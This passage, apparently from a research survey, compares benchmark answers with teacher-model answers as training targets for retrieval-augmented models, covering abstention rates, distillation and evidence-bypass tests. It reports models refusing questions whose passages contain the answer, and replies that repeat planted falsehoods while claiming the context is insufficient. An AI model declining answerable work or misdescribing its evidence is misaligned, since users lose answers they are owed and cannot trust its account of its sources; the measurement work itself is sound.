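| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 83.3% | 95.7% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.7% | 73.7% | 97.4% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 95.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 97.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.0% | 60.3% | 98.7% | 71.6% |
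| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.3% | 36.0% | 99.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 8.7% | 13.0% | 99.4% | 72.0% |

A developer who chose the most accurate teacher would pick Qwen3.5 27B, which failed to abstain on nearly two thirds of the unanswerable questions. Across the open models, accuracy rose with size, but abstention had no significant relationship with size. Abstention also had no significant relationship with release date across all 27 models. When passages were present, reasoning raised abstention by an average of 11.6 points in six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same average amount in the other seven models tested. Gemma 4 31B's abstention rate, for example, fell from 83.3% to 65.0%.

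More thorough retrieval also lowered abstention. Among 11 models, the average abstention rate fell from 56.8% with five passages to 51.7% with ten, and to 44.9% when the models could request further searches. In another comparison, of 12 models, the average was 59.4% with plain keyword search and 49.8% with the most elaborate pipeline, though few of the differences for individual models were significant. A likely reason is that a better retriever finds more passages that seem to answer the question but don't. Improving the retriever should leave fewer training questions with insufficient passages, but the teacher may do worse at labeling the remaining ones.

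Models did worse on business documents. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 227 cases in which the documents were on topic but lacked enough evidence. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, declined to answer in 42.7% of these cases, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct in only 6.6%. Besides declining when evidence was lacking, models had to follow the prompts' rules about format, tone and citations.

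A model's activations may encode that the passages lack the answer even when the model fails to abstain. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of a single layer in each of 16 models. Before the model had written anything, the classifier could distinguish sufficient, insufficient and contradictory passages with up to 91% accuracy. The replies often didn't reflect this information. Smaller models tended to answer regardless, and larger ones tended to refuse too often.

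Evidence on the newest flagship models is indirect. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct option was available, ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of the time, the Claude models 36.1 to 48.5%, the Gemini models about 6% and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol 0.2%. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one raised abstention by at most 11.1 percentage points. Abstention therefore depended much more on the model than on whether a correct option was available. If the same holds with retrieved passages, two equally capable teachers could produce very different training sets.

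### How much do the instructions matter?

A strict instruction can make a model abstain nearly every time the passages lack the answer. In Fasolino's tampering study, the small Llama model was told to answer only from the context, and it abstained in all 147 runs with irrelevant passages. If it had been used as a teacher in those runs, every training target would have been an abstention, which is consistent with the passages.

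Irrelevant passages are easy to recognize, however. Thakur and colleagues ran a harder test, with passages mostly about the right subject. They gave six open models one passage per question and told them to answer only from that passage. The models declined 93 to 99% of the unanswerable questions. They also declined 33 to 78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5 to 19% when they could use their own knowledge.

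Many of those extra refusals would make good training targets. For only 46% of the answerable questions, the single passage was the one containing the answer. In many of the other cases, the passage lacked the answer, so a model that followed the instruction had to decline.

The context-only prompt came from *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark on which models did much worse. It tested over 30 models, and even leading ones fell below 50% refusal accuracy on tasks with several documents. The researchers built the cases by making controlled changes to the wording, so the flaw in the context could be subtle. They also found that detecting a flaw and identifying what kind it was were separate skills. A strict prompt therefore seems to work best with short inputs and obvious gaps. A typical training example has five passages, some close to the answer, and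 probably falls between the two tests.

In *EnterpriseRAG*, explicit rules for handling missing information helped only a little. Miao and colleagues found that only two of the 13 models refused significantly more often when the prompt included such rules. The prompts with and without rules contained different questions, so this is weak evidence about the rules themselves. Unlike missing information, which a model has to infer, contradictions between documents are visible in the text, and the same rules clearly helped all 13 models notice them.

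Older and smaller models often failed to follow the instruction to reply "NO-RES" when the documents lacked the answer. In Cuconasu and colleagues' comparison of base and tuned models, the tuned version of Llama 2 7B gave this reply only 30.2% of the time when its one document lacked the answer, and the base version hardly ever did. Mistral 7B reached at most 43.0% after tuning. Misrahi and colleagues used a version of that model as their teacher. The rate usually fell when models were given more documents. For one tuned version of Llama 3 8B, it fell from 45.2% with five documents to 13.5% with eight.

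Without the instruction to reply "NO-RES", both versions of Llama 2 gave more correct answers from memory, and the base version still gave more than the other. With such models, the model version and the prompt wording both affect how many of a teacher's targets are abstentions and how many are answers from memory.

A model can also abstain when the passages contain the answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 25.9% of questions whose evidence was sufficient, GPT-5 on 6.5% and GPT-4.1 mini on 2.8%. In *DeclineCraft*, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to name the creature that scares off cave spiders, although the answer, armadillos, was in the top passage. Training a student model on this refusal would teach it to overlook passages that contain the answer.

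Some replies don't fit any of these categories. In Fasolino's runs with altered passages, 57.6% of the replies that repeated a planted falsehood then described the context as insufficient and declined to commit to an answer. A developer who searched for refusal phrases would count these as clean abstentions. In *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an AI system for research groups, the Qwen models declined when the search missed the relevant paper, even on some questions they could answer without any passages. A gpt-oss model ended its turn without a final answer on 162 of 199 questions, so a labelling program would have collected blanks from it.

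### What was the teacher given?

Only a teacher that sees the student's passages can abstain because they lack the answer. The table shows what to expect when the student's passages lack the answer, depending on what the teacher sees.

| Teacher's input | Likely target |
|---|---|
| The student's passages, with an instruction to use nothing else | Mostly abstentions |
| The student's passages, with permission to use memory | A mixture of abstentions, recalled answers and errors |
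| Different passages | An answer that may rest on text the student can't see |
| No passages | A recalled answer or a guess |
| The benchmark answer | An explanation of that answer, with no abstentions |

Without passages, a teacher can be wrong most of the time on a specialized subject. The models in *DeclineCraft* attempted 90.6% of the answerable Minecraft questions from memory, but their average accuracy was 24.3%, compared with 68.5% when they had five passages. Luo and colleagues' *SAIL* recipe kept answers that GPT-4 had written without search results. That would be risky for a subject like Minecraft. It suits general instructions better, because much of the knowledge they require is already in GPT-4.

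Giving the teacher the benchmark answer prevents wrong conclusions, but it also rules out abstention. RAFT and the reactor-licensing study by Hwang and colleagues both use this method. In the reactor-licensing study, Gemini 3 Flash had to explain why the correct option was right, so it had no reason to abstain, however little the passages helped. In *DeclineCraft*, the same model abstained on 71.3% of unanswerable questions.

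The student's passages came from a different retriever than the teacher's, so the teacher's explanation could contain many claims that the student's passages didn't support, whereas the benchmark answer was a single letter. Hwang and colleagues suspected that training on these explanations taught the student to make confident assertions that its passages didn't justify.

Their results fit this idea but don't establish it. All the students had passages at test time, and those trained with passages scored a little over 2 points lower than those trained without them. The team argued that the difference was too consistent to be noise. It appeared for both reactor types and for two ways of splitting the handbooks into extracts, but the four comparisons use only three trained models, and each overall difference is about 16 of 697 questions.

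Unsupported explanations can't be the whole cause either, because the student trained without passages learned from the same explanations, with nothing in its prompt to support them, and did better. The team's suspicion can be right only if training on an explanation beside the wrong passages does more harm than training on the explanation alone. The team also suggested that the handbook search may have returned such relevant text that learning to cope with bad passages helped little, or that the set of added weights may have been too small to learn both this skill and the subject.

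Hwang and colleagues proposed measuring how much the teacher's and student's passages overlap. If the mismatch causes the damage, most of it should come from examples with little overlap.

### Counting the unsupported targets

A hypothetical training set of 1,000 questions illustrates the combined effect of these choices. The retrieved passages contain enough information to answer 600 of the questions but not the other 400. In this example, all the benchmark answers are true, and for the 600 questions, both the benchmark and the teacher give correct answers that the passages support. For the other 400, the teacher recalls the correct answer to 200, abstains on 120 and gets 80 wrong.

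| Targets for the 400 questions | Supported | Unsupported but true | Unsupported and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark answers | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| All teacher answers | 120 | 200 | 80 |
| Teacher answers that match the benchmark | 0 | 200 | 0 |

The benchmark set has 400 unsupported targets, and the teacher set has 280. The teacher set is better by this count, but it also has 80 false answers, while the benchmark set has none.

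A natural way to remove those 80 is to keep only the teacher answers that match the benchmark. This also discards all 120 abstentions, because "the passage does not identify the laboratory" doesn't match "CERN". The 200 recalled answers stay. Unsupported targets fall from 28% of the training set to 25% (200 of 800), but the student no longer has any examples of abstaining. When the passages are insufficient, it now trains on the same answers the benchmark would have provided, for fewer questions.

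The effect also depends on what the student knows. Suppose the student can recall 90 of the 400 answers, and the teacher recalled those 90 too. The benchmark answers then give the student 90 targets that train recall and 310 that train guessing. The unfiltered teacher answers give it the same 90 recall targets but only 190 that train guessing (110 correct answers the student doesn't know and the 80 wrong ones). Training on this teacher's answers therefore encourages less guessing without reducing the training in recall, because the teacher abstained only on questions whose answers the student couldn't recall.

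If the teacher abstains on a share $a$ of $n$ questions with insufficient passages, the number of unsupported targets among them is

$$U = n\,(1-a)$$

In the example $a$ is 0.3, which gives 280. Gemini 3 Flash's abstention rate in *DeclineCraft*, 71.3%, would give about 115, and Qwen3-Next's 13.0% would give 348. These last two figures are probably too low for ordinary benchmark questions, because no model could know the answers to the Minecraft questions, while a teacher that knows the answer and may use its memory has less reason to abstain.

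Instructing the teacher to use only the passages could reduce the number of unsupported targets much further. If the teacher abstained at the 93 to 99% rates that Thakur and colleagues measured with a single passage, between 4 and 28 unsupported targets would remain. But a stricter teacher may also abstain on some of the 600 questions with sufficient passages. If it abstained on 10% of them, 60 targets would wrongly state that the passages lacked the answer. At Claude Sonnet 4's rate in *LIT-RAGBench*, about 155 would.

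## Do teacher answers train a model to use passages better than benchmark answers do?

Students trained on teacher answers tend to score higher than students trained on benchmark answers on tests that call for long answers, and about the same or lower on tests that call for short ones. A higher score doesn't show that a student uses its passages more. In the one experiment that tested this by editing the documents, students trained on a teacher's reasoning followed the documents less than students trained on answers alone.

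### The same questions with two kinds of target

Misrahi and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They fine-tuned two student models, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3 8B, on their 450,000 general-knowledge questions. One version of each student learned the benchmark answers, and another learned answers that Mistral-7B had written from the same five documents the student saw. They tested the students on general questions like those in training and on questions from 13 other domains, including biomedicine, personal finance, film plots and technical support. They used a language model to judge whether each reply agreed with the reference answer.

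The table gives the percentage of correct replies. The "context-critical" group has questions that nobody could answer without the documents, such as how many credits a particular university course carries.

| Test questions | 1B, untuned | 1B, benchmark answers | 1B, teacher answers | 8B, untuned | 8B, benchmark answers | 8B, teacher answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 53 | 65 | 64 | 65 | 71 | 66 |
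| Biomedical | 59 | 63 | 67 | 69 | 70 | 72 |
| Web search | 53 | 68 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 80 |
| Context-critical | 44 | 41 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 54 |
| Long-form | 52 | 42 | 61 | 61 | 49 | 67 |

Training on benchmark answers raised the students' scores on general and web-search questions but lowered them by 10 to 12 points on long-form questions. A third student, Mistral-7B itself, also lost 12 points on long-form questions after this training. Training on teacher answers raised scores on every type of question, though the larger student gained only a point on general questions.

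The teacher was slightly smaller than the 8B student and was not GPT-4, so that student's gains are unlikely to come from the teacher knowing more. The team also didn't separate the training questions by whether their documents contained the answer, so the averages can't show what either kind of target teaches when the answer is missing.

### Better reading or longer answers?

Misrahi and colleagues gave two reasons why teacher answers work better. The teacher's text resembles what an instruction-tuned model already writes, so the student can focus on learning to use the documents instead of a new format. The teacher's answers also include explanations based on the documents the student sees. A simpler possibility is that students trained on short answers keep writing short answers, which score badly when the reference is a paragraph.

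The results for individual datasets mostly favor the simpler explanation. These are for the 8B student:

| Dataset | Reference answers | Untuned | Benchmark answers | Teacher answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Short | 69.8 | 77.9 | 72.9 |
| PopQA (general facts) | Short | 60.0 | 64.2 | 58.6 |
| SearchQA (trivia) | Short | 74.5 | 82.4 | 79.7 |
| ParaphraseRC (film plots) | Short | 62.5 | 65.5 | 61.7 |
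| SyllabusQA (course details) | Mostly short | 25.7 | 34.6 | 36.6 |
| TechQA (technical support) | Long | 59.1 | 46.0 | 64.9 |
| FiQA (personal finance) | Long | 51.0 | 43.4 | 60.6 |

The context-critical group consists of three datasets, ParaphraseRC, SyllabusQA and TechQA, where memory doesn't help the student answer. Training on benchmark answers lowered the student's score only on TechQA, which has long answers. On ParaphraseRC, which asks about film plots, the student trained on benchmark answers did best. If benchmark answers had taught the student to ignore its documents, its score should have fallen on all three.

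The students' wording points the same way. On the long-form datasets, replies from the 8B student trained on benchmark answers contained 7% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 34% for the student trained on teacher answers. (The paper gives two figures for the untuned model, 34% and 42%.)

Short targets did less harm in another experiment, in which the team trained the 8B student on the same benchmark answers but updated only the weights that determine where the model attends. The student then scored 58% on long-form questions instead of 49%, and 54% on context-critical ones, as high as the student trained on teacher answers. With teacher answers, the choice of which weights to update made little difference.

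Length can't explain everything, however. The team also tested the students with ideal documents, which annotators had marked as containing the answer. On Natural Questions, the 8B student trained on teacher answers scored 86%, the one trained on benchmark answers 82% and the untuned model 83%. With ordinary retrieval, the student trained on teacher answers had scored 73% and the one trained on benchmark answers 78%. Ideal documents thus added 13 points for the student trained on teacher answers and 4 for the one trained on benchmark answers.

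One would expect this pattern if, when the retriever failed, the student trained on benchmark answers more often answered correctly from memory or by guessing, while the student trained on teacher answers depended on the documents. Misrahi and colleagues did not check this. The biomedical results make the comparison less certain because the students trained on benchmark answers scored lower with ideal documents than with retrieved ones, which is hard to explain. Still, with ideal documents, the students trained on teacher answers scored higher at both sizes and on both datasets, including on questions with short answers.

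The team also replaced four of the five documents with random ones. Outside the general domain, the 1B student trained on teacher answers kept 83% of its score and the one trained on benchmark answers kept 91%, which may mean that the teacher-trained student relied more on its documents. This is weak evidence, because on general questions the teacher-trained student kept more of its score than the other did (87% versus 83%).

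### Can the claim-level scores settle it?

Misrahi and colleagues also split the replies into claims with RAGChecker, the tool from Ru and colleagues. On datasets with long answers, the 1B student trained on teacher answers made more claims supported by its documents, and fewer unsupported claims, than the untuned model. But the untuned model often repeated the question before answering, and RAGChecker counts a sentence such as "The question is asking what prevents interest rates from rising" as an unsupported claim. The team found 96 such claims from the untuned model and 15 from the student, so part of the improvement is a difference in style.

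Self-knowledge, the share of claims that are correct but not in the documents, was zero for all three models on every dataset. The team concluded that the models answered from the documents and not from memory. That conclusion is too strong, because the score doesn't count wrong guesses or remembered claims that the documents happen to support. The zero is also suspicious, because the untuned 1B model answered 43% of the biomedical questions correctly without any documents. Since all three models scored the same, the result is not evidence that one kind of target caused more reliance on memory than the other.

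The team did not retrain the model on benchmark answers rewritten as full sentences or on teacher answers cut down to a phrase. Either test would separate the effect of an answer's length from the effect of whether the passages support it.

### Teacher answers for compressed passages

Related work from the same laboratory provides some independent evidence that training on benchmark answers can make models worse at reading passages. In *PISCO*, Louis, Dejean and Clinchant (2025) trained models to answer from compressed passages, in which eight vectors replaced each 128-token extract. Models that had learned to compress text could find a sentence hidden in a long document, but they became worse at this after fine-tuning on benchmark answers. A model can't do this task from memory, so the fine-tuned models must have become worse at locating the sentence or at reporting it.

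Louis and colleagues switched to teacher answers because of this loss. The teacher read five full passages for each of 453,000 questions, and the student learned to give the same answers from compressed versions of the passages. The student, built on Mistral-7B, averaged 68% on five question sets, compared with 71% without compression. An earlier method that used the same compression but trained on benchmark answers reached 61%.

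That earlier method also differed in other parts of its training, so the 7-point gap isn't all due to the targets. The test also counted a reply as correct if it contained the reference wording, which favors longer replies. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o preferred the newer model's replies 51 to 72% of the time, depending on the dataset.

These students imitated whatever the teacher wrote. *PISCO* needs no benchmark answers, so its training recipe doesn't filter out the teacher's mistakes. *Compression Beyond the Uncompressed* (2026) describes a later compression method that trains the student only on teacher answers that match the benchmark, on the grounds that copying the others reinforces bad behavior. Such a filter also discards the teacher's abstentions.

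### Training on the model's own answers

If a model learns best from text it might have written, it can serve as its own teacher. Finlayson and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B and 70B, using the questions and passages that Lin and colleagues assembled for *RA-DIT*. Each model wrote several answers to each question, some with the passages and some without, along with refusals. It then compared these candidates with the benchmark answer in a knockout tournament and kept the best match, or a refusal if none matched.

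The benchmark answer thus served as a check on the model's replies rather than as the training target. This changes what the model learns when the passages lack the answer. If it can answer correctly without them, its own reply stays in the training set, which trains recall even though the passages don't support the reply. If it can't, the target is a refusal, whereas ordinary training would have taught it to guess. A few lucky guesses probably also enter the training set, since the model has several attempts.

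The team measured precision, the share of attempted questions that the model got right. They also measured what they call recall, the number of correct answers divided by that number plus the refusals on questions whose passages contained the answer. If a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and refuses 20, of which 10 were answerable from the passages, its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/70, or 86%.

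| Training | 8B precision | 8B recall | 70B precision | 70B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9 | 78.4 | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Benchmark answers, no passages | 73.4 | 79.9 | 72.9 | 77.3 |
| Benchmark answers with passages | 79.2 | 80.2 | 75.2 | 77.5 |
| Self-written answers with passages | 80.6 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 79.2 |
| Self-written answers, preference training | 81.1 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 84.8 |

In the last row, the team used each question's selected answer and a rejected one, and trained the model to prefer the first.

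Training on self-written answers gave better results than training on benchmark answers on both measures, but mostly not because the models answered more questions correctly. The 8B models got 71.0% and 70.7% of all questions right. The 70B model trained on its own answers got slightly fewer right than the one trained on benchmark answers, and its refusal rate was 7 points higher than the untuned model's. Its higher precision came largely from refusing questions it was likely to get wrong. When asked when England last lost three matches in a row, the 8B model trained on benchmark answers said 1999–2000, about 18 years too early, while the other 8B model replied that it would need to review England's match history.

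There is also some evidence that students use passages better after training on self-written answers. Of the questions that the 8B student refused, 43% had passages containing the answer after training on benchmark answers, compared with 35% after training on self-written ones. Some of the refusals counted after benchmark training were not real refusals. For example, when asked when the Orleans hotel in Las Vegas was built, the student trained on benchmark answers replied that the Orleans was a hotel and casino in Las Vegas, even though one passage gave its opening date. The judge counted this as a refusal, which overstates that student's precision.

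The largest difference appeared when the team took the passages away. This table gives the precision of the 8B models:

| Training | No passages | One passage | Eight passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 70.6 | 78.4 |
| Benchmark answers, no passages | 55.1 | 69.9 | 75.5 |
| Benchmark answers with passages | 44.5 | 70.0 | 79.9 |
| Self-written answers with passages | 65.9 | 78.1 | 81.4 |
| Self-written answers, preference training | 71.1 | 78.2 | 81.9 |

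Without passages, the student trained on benchmark answers got more than half of the questions it attempted wrong. A student that had learned to recall more facts should have done better, so the result looks more like guessing. Weaker recall could also have contributed, and the team did not report how many questions each model attempted without passages.

Training on self-written answers beat training on benchmark answers by 8 points with one passage and by 1.5 points with eight. A single passage lacks the answer more often than eight do, so the recipe seems to help most when the evidence is poor. But it changes the wording of the targets, their connection to the passages and the use of refusals at once, and the refusals alone might account for much of the gain.

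### Self-written answers can contain false claims

Checking an answer against the benchmark catches a wrong conclusion but can miss a false statement in the reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, showed that models can learn such statements. They trained six open models on factual questions by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model writes its reasoning and an answer, and training makes the whole text more likely if the answer is correct. If a model reasons that Mount Everest is in Arizona but correctly names it as the highest mountain, training also reinforces the claim about Arizona. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false claim.

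The team turned each false claim $h$ into a multiple-choice question and measured how often the model chose it at successive points in training. Their memorization score is

$$m(h) = \text{average recall of } h \text{ after the model was rewarded for it} - \text{recall just before}$$

The average score was 4.83 points for false claims in rewarded answers and 0.17 for false claims the models made on questions outside the training set. When "None of the above" was the correct choice, the models chose it less often after the reward, by an average of 7.23 points. The model memorized a false claim almost equally strongly whether or not it was retracted later in the reasoning.

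Memorization was strongest on the hardest questions. The training method weights each attempt by taking its reward, subtracting the average reward for the model's attempts at the same question, and dividing by their standard deviation. A correct attempt gets a weight of about 2.6 if it is the only correct one out of eight, but only about 0.4 if seven are correct. Training therefore reinforces a false claim in a correct attempt much more strongly when correct attempts are rare.

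These experiments involved no retrieved passages, and choosing a false claim from a list differs from stating it unprompted. But they show a weakness in any recipe that checks only the final answer, including the one from Finlayson and colleagues. A teacher's explanation carries the same risk of false details, which a bare answer such as "CERN" avoids. The risk is probably greatest when the passages lack the answer, because the teacher then has to supply the supporting details from memory.

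### When the teacher scores the student's answer

Huang and colleagues reported a case in which training on benchmark answers worked much better than distillation from a teacher. They trained Qwen3 14B on HotpotQA, with short answers and the same retrieval throughout. Direct training on benchmark answers reached an F1 of 74.8. On-policy distillation from the larger Qwen3 32B reached 60.9 when the teacher was given the benchmark answer, and 58.7 when it was also given the supporting documents.

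The reason lies in which text each method trains on. Direct training raises the probability of every token in the benchmark answer. On-policy distillation starts from an answer $\hat{y}$ that the student wrote, and gives each of its tokens a weight:

$$A_t = \log \frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(\hat{y}_t)}{P_{\text{student}}(\hat{y}_t)}$$

Both probabilities depend on the question, the passages and the part of the answer already written. The teacher's also depends on the extra information that the student doesn't see. The loss, leaving aside a cap on extreme weights, is

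$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t A_t \log P_{\text{student}}(\hat{y}_t)$$

with $A_t$ treated as a fixed number. Replacing $\hat{y}$ with the benchmark answer and every $A_t$ with 1 gives the loss for direct training.

A correct answer can get a negative total weight. For example, a student might answer the Room 404 question with "According to the passage, it was CERN." The teacher has the answer, "CERN", and instructions to give nothing else, so it might assign "According" a probability of 0.01 where the student assigned 0.5. The weight of that token is ln(0.01/0.5), or −3.9. At "CERN", the teacher's probability might be 0.9 and the student's 0.6, for a weight of +0.4. Training then lowers the probability of the opening words much more strongly than it reinforces the answer.

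When the teacher with the documents chose between two of the student's answers, it picked a correct one 60.4% of the time, compared with 56.1% for a random choice. But in 57.6% of the correct answers it picked, the words that expressed the answer had a negative net weight, and in 78.2% the response as a whole had a negative net weight. A single training step on these responses still made the benchmark answer slightly more likely on average. A step on only the positively weighted answer words raised its likelihood more than twice as much, so the surrounding text mostly weakened the useful training signal.

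In on-policy distillation, the student must also produce the right answer before the teacher can reinforce it. The benchmark answer appeared in at least one of eight attempts for 69.3% of HotpotQA questions with a 32-token limit, and for 81.1% with a 128-token limit. This requirement helps when the passages lack the answer, because on-policy distillation can't make a token more likely if the student never writes it, although an informed teacher can still reinforce a lucky guess. Direct training and training on a teacher's written answer both make "CERN" more likely, even for a student that would never have written it.

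Huang and colleagues never trained a student on answers written by the teacher, so their result doesn't directly conflict with Misrahi and colleagues' result. One of their teachers, which had the benchmark answer in its prompt, scored 93.1 when it answered the questions itself, but the student it graded reached only 40.9. Training on that teacher's written answers would have been nearly the same as training on the benchmark answers.

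The size of the gap is also uncertain. In separate runs on the full HotpotQA development set, direct training scored 72.1 and distillation 66.0 when a strong model ranked the documents, but with keyword search they scored 58.5 and 57.9. Huang and colleagues warn against comparing runs from different experiments, so these figures are only a rough guide. Direct training also did best for a smaller Llama student on all three datasets they tried.

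### Editing the document to see whether the answer changes

Unlike these experiments, *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a student would follow a passage that contradicted its memory. The researchers used questions about scientific papers and edited the fact that determined each answer, along with every other mention that depended on it, so that the paper supported a different answer. A model shows what they call evidence bypass when it answers correctly from the original paper and then gives the same answer for the edited one.

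They trained three versions of Qwen3 4B with the same questions, documents, number of updates and amount of target text. One version was trained on bare answers. Another was trained on reasoning written by a 30-billion-parameter teacher, which they kept only when the teacher's final answer was correct. The third was trained by on-policy distillation from the same teacher. The last column of the table gives the share of claims in the replies that the document supported.

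| Training | Accuracy, original paper | Accuracy, edited paper | Evidence bypass | Abstained when evidence was deleted | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 22.0% | 69.8% |
| Bare answers | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 19.2% | 67.5% |
| Teacher's reasoning | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 16.0% | 64.2% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 14.4% | 57.0% |

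Accuracy on the original papers rose with each row of the table, while every measure of reliance on the document got worse. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the student that responded least to changes in the evidence. The differences between bare answers and the teacher's reasoning are modest, and each model's bypass rate covers a somewhat different set of questions because each model got different ones right. The team's main statistical test, which compared on-policy distillation with no training, found a clear effect.

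The training documents always contained the evidence, so unsupported targets can't be the cause. The student's memory seems to be involved. The team sorted the questions by how strongly the untrained student preferred the original answer without seeing the paper. On-policy distillation raised bypass by about 5 points in the quarter of questions with the weakest preference and by 20 points in the quarter with the strongest. This fits the account in *Context-Parametric Inversion*. The higher bypass after training on written reasoning fits it too, since long targets may contain more words that a model can predict without the document.

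The results depended heavily on what the teacher saw. When Xu and colleagues pointed the teacher to the exact passage that determined the answer, on-policy distillation raised accuracy to 60.6% on the original papers and 52.6% on the edited ones, and lowered bypass to 14.8%, below the untrained student's rate. Using a teacher therefore doesn't necessarily make the student rely less on the document.

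They also trained a student on pairs of documents $x^0$ and $x^1$ that supported different answers, $a^0$ and $a^1$, to the same question. An extra term in the loss penalized the student unless each document's own answer was ahead by a margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \sum_{b \in \{0,1\}} \max\left(0,\; m - s(a^b \mid x^b) + s(a^{1-b} \mid x^b)\right)$$

Here $s$ is the average log-probability per token that the student gives an answer. A student that ignores the document gives each answer the same score both times, so it can't satisfy both halves. Compared with ordinary on-policy distillation, this method lowered bypass from 35.8% to 25.9% and raised abstention on deleted evidence from 14.4% to 19.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on the original papers by half a point. Bypass was still higher than before any training.

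### Which disagreements are real?

The studies compared different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Comparison | Test | Measure | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrahi and colleagues, general questions | Benchmark or teacher answers | Short answers, similar to training | Judged correctness | Benchmark answers (8B), nearly equal (1B) |
| Misrahi and colleagues, long-form questions | Benchmark or teacher answers | Long answers, new domains | Judged correctness | Teacher answers |
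| Finlayson and colleagues | Benchmark or self-written answers | Mostly short answers | Precision and recall | Self-written answers |
| Huang and colleagues | Benchmark answers or on-policy distillation | Short answers, same dataset as training | Word overlap (F1) | Benchmark answers |
| Xu and colleagues, original papers | Bare answers, teacher's reasoning or on-policy distillation | Short answers, same dataset as training | Accuracy | On-policy distillation |
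| Xu and colleagues, edited papers | The same | The same, with one fact changed | Accuracy and bypass | Bare answers |

The findings of Misrahi and colleagues and those of Huang and colleagues are mostly compatible, though they seem to conflict. In both studies, benchmark answers did about as well as teacher answers or better when the test resembled the training data and the answers were short. Teacher answers did better mainly on long replies in new domains, which Huang and colleagues did not test.

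The choice of measure can also reverse a result. On Natural Questions, the 8B student trained on benchmark answers scored 78% with the judge, and the one trained on teacher answers scored 73%. By the share of reference words that appeared in the replies, the student trained on teacher answers led by 76% to 69%. F1, by contrast, penalizes extra words. If the reference is "CERN", the reply "CERN" has an F1 of 1, while "It was CERN" has an F1 of 0.5 because only one of its three words matches.

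Giving the teacher evidence helped in one of the two studies of on-policy distillation and lowered F1 on HotpotQA in the other, but the teachers started with different information. Huang and colleagues added evidence for a teacher that already had the answer, while the teacher in the other study had only the document until the team pointed out the relevant passage. When Huang and colleagues compared a teacher that had both the answer and the evidence with one that had neither, the informed teacher's student scored 61.3 and the other teacher's student scored 44.9. The studies also computed the loss differently, with one scoring only the tokens the student wrote and the other comparing the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

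The disagreement about how teacher-written text affects reliance on passages is harder to explain. Misrahi and colleagues found more supported claims after training on teacher answers, while Xu and colleagues found fewer after training on a teacher's reasoning, although both teachers had read the same text as their students. Differences in style between the replies may have inflated the first result. One team also trained instruction-tuned models while the other trained base models, and reasoning may teach different habits from a direct answer. Editing the passages given to the students trained on 450,000 questions would show whether those students follow the passages or have only learned to write answers that agree with them.

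## How should training examples whose passages lack the answer be handled?

The right way to handle these examples depends on what the trained model should do when retrieval fails. Some researchers want it to abstain, while others want it to give its best answer, from memory if necessary.

### Abstain or answer from memory?

The case for abstaining is strongest where people act on answers they can't easily check. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) gives the example of a medical system that retrieves a guideline and recommends the right heart drug. The system then justifies the choice with a 38% reduction in cardiovascular events, a figure from its parametric memory, when the trial found 14%. A doctor who believes the figure may monitor the patient less closely or dismiss other treatments. Even a correct answer from memory is of limited use to this doctor, because it has no source to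 look up.

The case for answering from memory is strongest when the model has had a chance to learn the material. Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation*, consider companies whose documents are fixed and available before training. A retriever will sometimes miss the right page, but fine-tuning can also store the page's contents in the model's weights, in which case a refusal would withhold an answer the model could give. Joren and colleagues' finding that strong models often answer correctly despite insufficient passages supports this view. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also prompts the model to use its own knowledge if the passages don't help.

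Much of the disagreement comes down to how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $c$. A model that would be right with probability $p$ gains $p - (1-p)c$ on average by answering, so it should answer when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The threshold is 50% if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, and 90% if it does nine times as much harm. The formula leaves out the value of a source that the user can check, so a hospital might reject answers from memory even if 95% of them were right.

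In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in which the model first labels the passages sufficient or insufficient. If they are insufficient, the model may still give its best answer, with a warning that the passages don't support it.

Each position implies a different training target. If the passage retrieved for the Room 404 question only explains mistyped addresses, a developer who wants abstention would train on "The passages do not identify the laboratory." One who wants memory as a fallback would train on "CERN", and one who wants the compromise would train on the abstention followed by a flagged "CERN". Training on "CERN" alone makes sense only if the student already knows the fact or the developer intends to teach it, because otherwise it trains the student to guess.

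### Dropping the example

The simplest treatment is to remove every example whose passages don't support the target, but then the student gets no training on failed retrievals. Oestreich and colleagues trained a student only on relevant passages, and it went on to treat random text as relevant. Dropping examples also skews the training set towards well-covered subjects, since retrievers fail most often on obscure ones.

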